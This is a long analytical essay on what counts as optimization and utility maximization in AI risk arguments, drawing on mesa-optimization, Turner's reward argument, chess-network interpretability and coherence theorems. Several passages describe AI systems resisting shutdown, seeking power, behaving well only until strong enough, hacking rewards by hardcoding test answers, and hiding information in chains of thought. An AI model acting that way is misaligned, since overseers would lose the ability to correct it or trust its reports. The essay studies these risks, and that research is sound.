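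A satellite is not an optimizing system, because if something nudges it, it stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls in motion aren't one either, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. It rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it up the side, but a barrier stops it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome the barrier too, so Flint counts it as more robust. The robot also makes the system easier to redirect, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different target, which no tiny change to the valley would do.

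This definition gives more sensible results than the bits measure in some cases. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that a bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small set of positions. If each of 100 molecules would otherwise be equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle, the cap scores 100 bits. On Flint's definition, the cap isn't optimizing anything, because a molecule that escapes has no tendency to return. Rocks don't count as optimizers either, because a rock that is moved has no tendency to go back.

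Filan also asked whether a man's liver optimizes for making money, since he couldn't earn any without it. Flint replied that the man and the economy around him form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing may have no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He made the same point about trees, which regrow lost branches but have no separate part that steers the growth. His argument leaves open whether a trained system is itself an optimizer.

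Under Flint's definition, the observer can't invent a ranking, because the target has to be somewhere the system actually returns to. But the observer still decides where the system ends, which disturbances matter and how long to watch, since every sealed system eventually runs out of energy and decays. Calling the target set small also requires a way of counting configurations. Flint relies on this when he says that the universe is at most a very weak optimizing system. It drifts toward disorder, but nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Someone who grouped configurations differently could reach a different conclusion.

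A reviewer commenting under Flint's essay objected that its definition is too broad for thinking about AI risk, because it would also make pandemics and runaway global warming optimization risks, although they need very different solutions. The reviewer thought the definition was missing learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goal in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The objection is sound, but the last step of the classic argument requires a system that reaches its target even when people interfere, and Flint's robustness still comes closer to that than the bits measure does.

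### Later formulas

Other researchers still measured optimization in bits but tried to improve the formula. A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so achieving the second-best of three outcomes earns the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Utilities would capture the difference, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore rejects any formula whose result changes when someone doubles every utility or adds a constant to all of them.

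Its own attempt measures each outcome's utility by how far it is above the worst outcome's. It then calculates what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, achieving the best scores about 0.6 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −998 raises that score to about 1.6 bits.

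The same researchers later listed six conditions that a good measure should meet, including those about zero and unit, and proved that only rescaled versions of expected utility meet all six. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, suggested dropping one of the conditions and measuring the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good. This avoids crediting an agent for wasted effort, but someone still has to supply the default and the utilities.

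*Order-theoretic optimization* instead defines optimization without utilities, as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and warns against assuming that the ordering is the system's own preference. But a ranking alone doesn't determine how to score a whole history. If a system passes through its 5th-best state, then its 900th, then its 40th, its score could be the best, the middle or the worst of these. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls this choice another free parameter.

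*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) makes the most ambitious attempt to define optimization without relying on an observer. Existing definitions of disorder in physics depend on somebody's probabilities. The paper instead uses the length of the shortest computer program that would print a description of a physical state. A box with all its particles in one corner has a short program, while particles scattered at random need a long one. A system's remaining capacity to optimize then doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, just as the free space in a computer's memory doesn't. Someone must still decide how finely to divide physical states, how to encode them and which computer runs the program, though the last choice probably matters little in practice. The measure also captures only how ordered a state is. An ordered arrangement of atoms might be a hospital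 or a heap of paperclips, and saying which one a system steers toward still requires specifying a target.

### Do the pessimists still need a number?

People who worry about AI now mostly use the notion informally. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail notes that people feel they "know it when they see it", but treats the definition as an unsolved core problem because it thinks the danger of AI comes from the ability to optimize the environment strongly. People still use the effort sense in the phrase "optimization pressure", which means what training does to a network. Some pessimists argue, for example, without relying on a score in bits, that this pressure acts on a clever system's abilities but not on its goals, because a system that knows it is in training will seek a high reward whatever it wants.

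When the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that people should be concerned mainly about the potential power of autonomous machines. This reply concedes little, because loss of control is the result of a contest, which can be judged without a universal scale. Only one side could win the match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, and anyone could see which did without counting chess positions. Likewise, the last step of the doom argument requires only that an AI would get its preferred outcome when people tried to prevent it. This claim mostly avoids the problems with rankings, groupings and baselines because it specifies both sides' aims and the obstacle.

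Without the number, pessimists lose the argument that a stronger optimizer is more dangerous because it hits a smaller target, and almost no small targets include living humans. The AI with the coin shows why that argument is unreliable. Its target covers half of all outcomes, and the damage comes entirely from how it makes sure of hitting it. Whether a capable system would go to such lengths depends on how it chooses its means, as Jenner and Treutlein's argument about dangerous routes also assumed, and we can't determine that from any score for the outcome.

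## When is a product of optimization itself an optimizer?

People often predict how a capable system will choose its means by looking at how engineers trained it. For example, they conclude that a network trained to win at chess is trying to win. They slide from "training optimized the system for X" to "the system optimizes for X".

That slide combines the claim that the trained system optimizes for something with the claim that the something is X. Pessimists don't rely on the second claim, since Yudkowsky's paperclip machine ends up with a goal its makers never intended. But they do need the first, and an object can be the product of a great deal of optimization without optimizing for anything itself.

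### The bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan worried that engineers might train a network to earn a high reward without realizing that it was itself searching for actions that scored well by some other measure. The same actions could score well on both measures throughout training but not afterward. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that someone could apply by reading a program, before running it.

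Definitions based on results can't distinguish an optimizer from a product of optimization. Many of them hold that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that test, the cap on a water bottle optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan objected that the cap's designer did the optimizing, and the cap is just the rigid object that resulted.

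Yudkowsky's rule about short descriptions excludes the bottle cap, since it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as something with wishes. Filan was uneasy about relying on this rule, because he thought a program that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its code, should still count as an optimizer. His example of the liver and the bank balance was also harder to exclude this way than the bottle cap, because a liver has no simple description.

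The test based on results can also miss a real optimizer, as Filan noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a chess program searches for the best move, and a backup program would play the same move if the first one broke. Removing the first program doesn't change the move, so the test wrongly implies that the program isn't optimizing.

### Defining an optimizer by its internal search

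*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses the bottle cap example and proposes defining an optimizer by what happens inside a system. Under this definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents.

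This definition of an optimizer includes a program that plans a route by comparing possible routes, and the training algorithm itself, which searches for network settings that score well. It also includes humans, because they compare plans in their heads. It excludes bottle caps, most networks that classify images, and plants, which carry out rules that evolution selected in advance.

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system that meets the definition a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. Its objective can differ from the one engineers used in training. They imagine a system that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to search for doors or for red things, and both earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that learned to search for red things will navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the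 door. Similarly, people were selected for passing on their genes, but they pursue other things and some decide not to have children.

On this definition, a system's training and success are not enough to show whether it is an optimizer. But Hubinger and colleagues admitted that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, which made it hard to judge whether a given network was one. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for having one. Filan, reviewing his own post later, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed the definition he had asked for.

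Even a clear case of an optimizer may be harmless. A chess engine easily meets the definition, but it searches only through moves on a board. The doom argument requires a system that searches through actions in the real world, including actions that affect the people in charge of it.

### Steering without searching

Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle-cap example in conversation with Filan, thought the 2019 definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he distinguished two things people call optimization. A *selection* process can try many options, evaluate each one and keep the best. Training is like this because it can try millions of settings of a network before anyone uses the result. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies one path and has to correct its course as information comes in.

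Thermostats and plants are both controllers, and neither compares plans. A thermostat is simple, but a plant is very complicated and achieves complicated things in a complicated environment. A guided missile may even track its target's position and use a fixed formula to calculate how to reach it. Such a missile would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it never searches.

A chess program is a controller because it gets one attempt at each game, but it also searches through many possibilities to choose each move. Demski wrote that people build their most powerful controllers by putting search inside them. Still, he thought that controllers start to resemble agents at some point before they contain search.

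Whether a system searches affects which parts of the doom argument apply to it. Demski thought a controller that doesn't search could be severely misaligned, but wouldn't explicitly plan to behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave. He added that nobody understood learned optimizers well enough to be confident of this. If he is right, a powerful controller without search could still do great damage, but people would have a better chance of noticing the danger in advance.

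Grace imagined a system with even less internal processing, made of a huge number of if-then rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North" and "if hands are by legs and body is in kitchen, raise hands to waist". With enough well-chosen rules, she expects it could reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media account.

The reflex machine would not find new routes to its target, because nothing in it compares routes. If someone blocked the hallway with a sofa, a planner with the goal of a clean kitchen would consider the back door, while the reflex machine would keep trying to move north unless its designers had included a rule about sofas. A planner might also work out that nobody will tidy the kitchen if its owner switches it off. The reflex machine has no step at which that consequence could affect what it does. Grace also sees no pressure on the machine to become more coherent,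 unless some of its rules happen to trigger thoughts about improving itself.

That exception is broader than it sounds, because every computer program consists of simple rules at the lowest level, including a chess engine that examines millions of positions. A system made of reflexes can therefore still be an optimizer if the reflexes together generate options, predict their results and pick one. Grace's machine doesn't do this because she imagined rules that go straight from situations to movements. Whether training produces rules like hers is an empirical question.

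### Working out an answer or recalling one

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, distinguished two kinds of optimization by when they happen. *Direct* optimization works out an answer to each problem as it comes up, as a chess program does when it explores the moves available in the current position. *Amortized* optimization happens beforehand, when a system learns from a large set of problems and good answers. The system can then answer a new problem in one step, with little computation. The name comes from spreading the computation used for learning over many later uses.

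Millidge thought the two kinds raise different safety problems. Given more computing time, a direct optimizer can search further and do something unlike anything it has done before, whereas an amortized optimizer generalizes from its examples and its behavior tends to stay near them. Yudkowsky's imagined AI is a direct optimizer with no limit on its power, but almost all machine learning when Millidge wrote was amortized. He expected, though he was very unsure, that highly capable AI would combine the two and rely mostly on amortized skill, as people do when they act out of habit until something unfamiliar makes them stop and plan.

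An amortized system can still be dangerous. If training taught a model the habit of gaining power, as in the argument Amodei restated, it could carry that habit into the real world without any search. But Omohundro's chess robot resists its owner because of a calculation, whereas an amortized robot would resist only if resisting were similar enough to something that had worked in training.

### What reward does in training

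Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not have been about reward. Many people had expected a very capable system trained with reward to want reward.

His example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. The AI's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so the button strengthens its tendency to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. If the AI cares about clearing trash and later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would reinforce pressing buttons and it would eventually stop clearing trash.

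Turner answered the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red object around, training equally favors seeking reward, the place and red things. The objection would also imply that people care above all about spreading their genes, which they don't. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* similarly argues that AI systems with very different motives could all behave in ways that score highly in training, including systems that want reward, systems with a mixture of context-dependent habits and systems with an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

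Turner limited his argument to training methods that adjust a system's behavior directly, without giving it a planner. He agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes reward, would seek it in ways that harm everyone else. He originally asked why an AI early in training would think about reward any more than about the color of the walls. In 2025, he conceded that a language model, which learns from text before it receives any reward, could think about reward from the start, and that training might then reinforce those thoughts. The writer Gwern thinks reward is the optimization target for a broad range of methods, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the LessWrong forum.

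Language models often "hack" their rewards, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In his follow-up, Turner distinguishes this from pursuing reward for its own sake, because the model has found an unintended solution to the task and may not have reward as its goal.

His argument is little comfort to someone worried about catastrophe. He expects a smart trained agent to "intelligently optimize" for something like putting trash away, so he disputes what the agent optimizes for, not whether it does. Pessimists need another argument to establish what it optimizes for.

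### Why hard, varied tasks might favor search

Pessimists can accept that bottle caps, plants and reflex machines are not optimizers and still expect powerful AI to be different. A system that only has rules for familiar situations will fail in unfamiliar ones. If companies train AI on difficult tasks that vary widely, training should favor systems that can work out what to do. A general way to search for good actions may also be simpler to learn than a separate rule for every situation.

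Hubinger and colleagues made a rough model of this. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, in the sense of Yudkowsky's measure, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each require completely different behavior. Training can use all its bits to prepare rules, which gives each situation P/N bits. Or it can use f(x) of them to build an internal search that contributes x bits wherever the system goes. Each situation then gets:

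(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 bits and suppose that a search worth 50 bits costs 500 to build:

| Kinds of situation (invented figures) | Rules only | Rules and a search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 bits | 150 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 55 bits |

Rules win when there are only a few kinds of situation. With a hundred, they are spread too thin, and the search wins easily.

The result depends heavily on N, the number of distinct situations, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of it was somewhat vague. The model assumes that nothing learned in one kind of situation helps in another. But if a rule for tidying kitchens also works in bathrooms, the two situations behave almost like one, and the advantage of search shrinks. Nobody has counted how many distinct situations a language model faces.

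They also gave reasons why training might not produce search. Engineers who want fast answers penalize long calculations, which favors rules worked out in advance. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search mechanism that is useless until most of it is in place. These reasons conflict with the reasons to expect search, and the model is not enough to determine which are stronger. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks.

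### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a hand-written search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. (Erik Jenner also co-wrote the reply to Grace.) On its own, the network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

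They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version couldn't. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance one with a piece missing. Then they copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this changed the network's choice a lot, that square had held important information.

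Interfering with the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply lowered the odds of the correct move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Interfering with the most important of the squares with no special role had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

They also found a part of the network that carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, did at least as much harm as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. They trained a simple program to predict the future landing square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy.

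This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It doesn't show that the network is an optimizer in the 2019 sense, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) partly filled that gap in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

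Leela's network was also trained in an unusual way, to imitate the moves an engine chose by searching. In Millidge's terms, it is an amortized copy of a direct optimizer, so it may be more likely to contain look-ahead than a network trained on something else.

### Planning in other networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from reward, without such a teacher or a built-in planning program. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. Bush and colleagues looked for concepts in the agent's internal state that would be useful for planning, watched plans form there and then altered the plans, which changed what the agent did.

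The method they found resembles searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The agent also began to benefit from extra computing time before a move at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. A reflex machine would gain nothing from extra time, so this agent comes closer to the 2019 definition than the chess network does. But it plays one small game with fixed rules. Its network is also recurrent, meaning it feeds its internal state back into itself, which makes repeated calculation easier.

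The evidence for planning in language models is more limited. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that when the first line ended in "grab it", the model represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This is planning in the sense that a later word shapes the earlier ones. But the plan covers a single line of verse, and a few examples can't show how often the model plans or whether it does so on tasks that matter more.

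### A network can find the answer and not use it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the network finally chose a different one. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

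The look-ahead worked in the forgotten puzzles too. A program reading the network's internal numbers could identify the future move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles. However, later layers favored safer play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers adjusted its internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

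Besides suggesting moves, the network predicts who will win from a given position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. If it had chosen by comparing those ratings, it would have solved nearly all of them. So the network can look ahead and score positions, but it doesn't reliably pick the move with the best score. The training objective doesn't explain these failures, because the search program that supplied the training examples would have spent 93 percent of its effort on the winning move.

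Sandmann and colleagues ran their main causal tests on a single network and didn't find out exactly how its later layers produce the preference for safe play. Even so, their result suggests that finding a planning mechanism inside a network isn't enough to conclude that the network's behavior follows from it.

### How well does the pessimists' reply hold up?

These experiments support the reply. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network able to play chess well on its own would have to learn something like the search that engineers usually add by hand. Leela's network seems to have learned at least part of such a search. Grace's 2022 guess that training mostly produces bundles of reflexes now looks too simple, at least for games where thinking ahead helps.

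Jenner and colleagues found 78 components in Leela's network, out of 360 of that type, whose connections closely follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. The network seems to use them to examine what a piece could do after a future move. This machinery can look ahead only in chess, so it is not general search. The experiments on forgotten puzzles also show that a network can have both reflexes and look-ahead, and that the reflexes sometimes override the look-ahead.

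However, a chess network is a poor place to look for general search, which it doesn't need to play chess. Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts general search in systems that face a great variety of tasks, and language models are the obvious candidates. Nobody has yet found a general planner that controls a language model's behavior across unrelated tasks, but large networks are hard to inspect, so this isn't strong evidence that none exists.

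### Search outside the network

Engineers have meanwhile found an easier way to add search to language models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can try one approach, notice a mistake and try another. With tools, it can also run a program and read the result. Millidge had already described asking a model to write out its reasoning as a way to get basic direct optimization from an amortized system. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as searching through possible chains of thought, guided by the network.

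This makes the question about the network's internals less decisive. An AI agent might write five versions of a program, run a set of tests on each and keep the version that passes. Even if the network is as amortized as Millidge thought, the agent as a whole searches through options and scores them by an explicit objective, so it meets the 2019 definition and performs selection in Demski's sense. Unlike Grace's machine, it can also find a solution that was not in its training, if the network proposes that solution and it passes the tests.

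People can follow some of this search more easily than calculations inside a network, because the model writes it in words. Millidge warned that this may not last, since a model could learn to hide information in its text for its own later use. What a model has to compute and what it can recall also change over time. Engineers train models on chains of thought that led to correct answers, so the models learn to do quickly what they once had to work out.

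Evidence from chess suggests that more search can overcome learned habits. When Sandmann and colleagues recombined Leela's network with its search program, the engine found the forgotten solutions if it had enough time to search. The network's preference for safe moves slowed the search but didn't stop it. This preference is a habit from training that conflicts with winning, though it has nothing to do with AI safety. If language models work the same way, cautious habits from training may restrain a model that answers immediately but matter less the longer a model searches.

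Language models may not search in quite the same way as chess engines. The rules of chess determine which positions are wins, whereas a language model often judges the ideas it proposes, so its habits can affect both steps. The comparison is closest where something outside the model supplies the score, as the tests do for the programming agent. But that score measures success at a task somebody set. An agent that searches hard for a program that passes the tests might have no aim once they pass, and the classic argument requires a machine that still has one.

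## Is "utility maximizer" a claim that could be false?

In the classic arguments, a machine never runs out of aims because it is a utility maximizer, and finishing one task only changes which action has the highest expected utility. Some critics think this description is false of many capable systems, while others think people can make it true of anything, including a rock. Both can be right, because what the description rules out depends on what counts as an outcome.

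### The theorem behind the phrase

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses among lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
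- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

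An agent fits a utility function if we can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The agent doesn't have to know the numbers or calculate anything.

Suppose an agent likes a holiday better than a book and a book better than nothing. We can score the holiday 1 and nothing 0, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If the agent would accept a 30 percent chance of the holiday in place of the book, but no smaller chance, the book scores 0.3. If the agent maximizes expected utility, that one answer determines many of its other choices. It must prefer a 25 percent chance of the holiday, with an expected utility of 0.25, to an 80 percent chance of the book, with an expected utility of 0.24. If it chooses the chance of the book, it isn't maximizing the expected value of any utility function over these three outcomes.

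The claim can therefore be false, and it seems to be false of many people. In a dollar version of a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function over amounts of money allows both. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each side, and by independence a part that both sides share shouldn't matter.

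A defender of the theory can say that winning nothing after refusing a certain million is a different and worse outcome than ordinary bad luck, because it brings regret. If the two count as separate outcomes, a utility function fits again. This seems reasonable for Allais's choices, but if defenders may always add outcomes, no pattern of choices could show the theory to be false.

### Three dollars poorer

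The theorem doesn't show that any real agent meets its conditions. Writers on AI risk usually argue for that with the *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent loses money because its preferences violate one of the conditions. Omohundro's traveler who drives in circles is an informal version.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. If it has A, it will pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is three dollars poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

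An agent that sees all three offers coming can avoid being exploited if the trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses one. When it holds C, it can work out that taking B would lead it on to A, which it likes less than C. So it keeps C, having paid one dollar for something it preferred to what it had. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a higher standard in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A successful argument must show an otherwise rational agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. He offers such arguments for all four conditions.

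### A utility function for any behavior

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can't predict anything about a system's behavior from coherence alone. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives a score of 1 to the actual history, meaning everything the system ever does and everything that happens around it, and 0 to every other possible history. The system maximizes this function whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the same construction to conclude that coherence is consistent with any behavior, and so doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

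The construction works even for an agent that has been money-pumped. If outcomes are whole histories, then "had A throughout" and "went around the circle and paid three dollars" are different outcomes, and the construction assigns 1 to the one the agent got. The trades are a loss only if we assume that the agent cares about which item and how much money it ends up with, and not about the route.

| What the utility function may score | Does the pumped agent maximize one? | What the label then predicts |
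|---|---|---|
| Whole histories, including the agent's own actions | Yes | Nothing |
| The item and money it ends up with | No | It won't pay to go in a circle |
| The state of the outside world long afterward | No | It will also gather resources if they improve that state |

To restore the prediction, we have to score only states of the world outside the agent, ignore how the agent reached them, and use the same scores in every situation. Someone who learned the scores from some of the agent's choices could then predict the others, as in the book and holiday example. The doom argument also requires that these states lie far enough in the future and depend enough on resources to make seizing power worthwhile.

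Watching a system in many situations isn't enough to test whether it is a utility maximizer unless we also restrict what counts as an outcome. If the system's own actions count, a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the system does what its program dictates will fit its behavior in every situation we could test.

But the restriction is an extra premise about what the machine cares about, and it doesn't follow from the theorem or the money pump argument. For example, a machine might rank its own honesty, or never resisting shutdown, above everything else. Its preferences could meet all four conditions, and no trader could money-pump it, yet it would not behave like Omohundro's chess robot.

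In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez granted that Shah's argument is technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace (2021) also responded to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As her title indicates, she was concerned with a pressure on systems rather than with what logically follows from a definition. In her later list of arguments, this becomes the claim that systems with some goal-directedness may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

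That version survives Shah's construction because it starts from a system that already cares about things in the world and so has something to lose. But it also gives pessimists less support. A system that cares about nothing outside itself loses nothing when a trader takes its money, so the pressure could sharpen an existing aim but couldn't create one.

### What is a human's utility function about?

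In an online conversation with Yudkowsky about expected utility in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what entities a utility function is defined over in the case of a human.

Yudkowsky didn't name a kind of entity. He said that Ngo would need to do exercises to understand the concept as he did, but that he didn't know how to prescribe them. One exercise might be to take an agent, perhaps a person, whose choices supposedly couldn't obey expected utility, and work out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up. He suggested doing this a few dozen times.

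Ngo then imagined an agent with a concept such as honor that leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky thought that either an observer can see honor as helping the agent "navigate a path through time to a destination", or optimization for other outcomes wouldn't have produced honor.

In an invented example of the first possibility, a trader refuses to cheat a customer out of $100, and his reputation then brings in an extra $30 a year for five years. His honor earned him $150, even if he never thought of it as an investment. Under the second possibility, the trader's honor never pays, and Yudkowsky's view implies that a process selecting hard for wealth wouldn't have made him honorable.

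Ngo replied that people often don't see their principles as means to anything. His example was the instinct not to kill, which evolution nevertheless produced. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's ability to see their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it. He added that nobody has to think about why 2 + 2 = 4 for it to be the right answer when counting sheep. (He also doubted that an instinct not to kill is universal among human cultures.)

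He is right that behavior can serve an end the agent couldn't state. But nobody can mark his exercises without answering Ngo's question. If the trader's utility function covers only money, refusing the $100 may be a mistake. If it also covers his own conduct, the refusal isn't a mistake, but the trader is again one of the agents Shah's construction fits too easily.

Yudkowsky's second possibility does contain a claim that could be false, namely that strong optimization for results won't leave behind rules that get in the way of those results. The chess network Leela is a small counterexample. Its preference for quiet moves survived training, even though it makes the network pass up winning moves it had already found. A pessimist could answer that more training would remove the preference, and people could test that prediction.

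When Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted, Yudkowsky offered a forecast about AI. He expects that a system trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh aspects of outcomes by how much it values them, weigh possible futures by how likely they are, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources among competing plans. This could be wrong, since a system might divide its effort by habit instead. But Yudkowsky hedged the forecast with "by default, usually, roughly" and didn't say how rough the multiplication could be before the forecast failed. Ngo wanted successful predictions about things people could already check.

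A commenter on their conversation made a more exact prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again, wasting energy each time. If it uses its resources efficiently, it should shut down one of the two routes. More generally, it should be possible to give every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The commenter allowed that an apparent exception might give the cell some benefit biologists haven't noticed, but said that if they looked and found none, it would be a very big strike against the theory. This prediction can be tested because the commenter specified the outcomes in advance, as amounts of substances in a cell, but nobody has specified the outcomes for an advanced AI.

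### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the money-pump argument at an earlier step. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited theorems that supposedly prove that any agent who isn't an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley went through the theorems and found that none of them proves this claim about agents.

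| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and two similar ones by others | Preferences fit a utility function exactly when they meet certain conditions | It doesn't mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
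| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses, but they aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent will behave. Thornley thinks one of these assumptions, which concerns completeness, is probably false. Completeness can seem too obvious to need defense. An agent forced to choose will pick one option more often or pick both equally, so it seems it must have a preference or be indifferent.

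Thornley answers that there are two ways to lack a preference, and we can distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with preferential gaps has incomplete preferences, and no utility function can represent them.

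There is a money pump for such an agent too. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album for both. The agent doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it may accept again and end up with the egg but without the dollar.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests it could adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects it against every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows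 what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

The difference could affect whether a machine resists shutdown. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, a machine with a preferential gap between stopping today and stopping next year would have no reason to give anything up for the extra time. Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have such gaps.

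### Do the gaps survive?

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said the title was straightforwardly wrong because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb.

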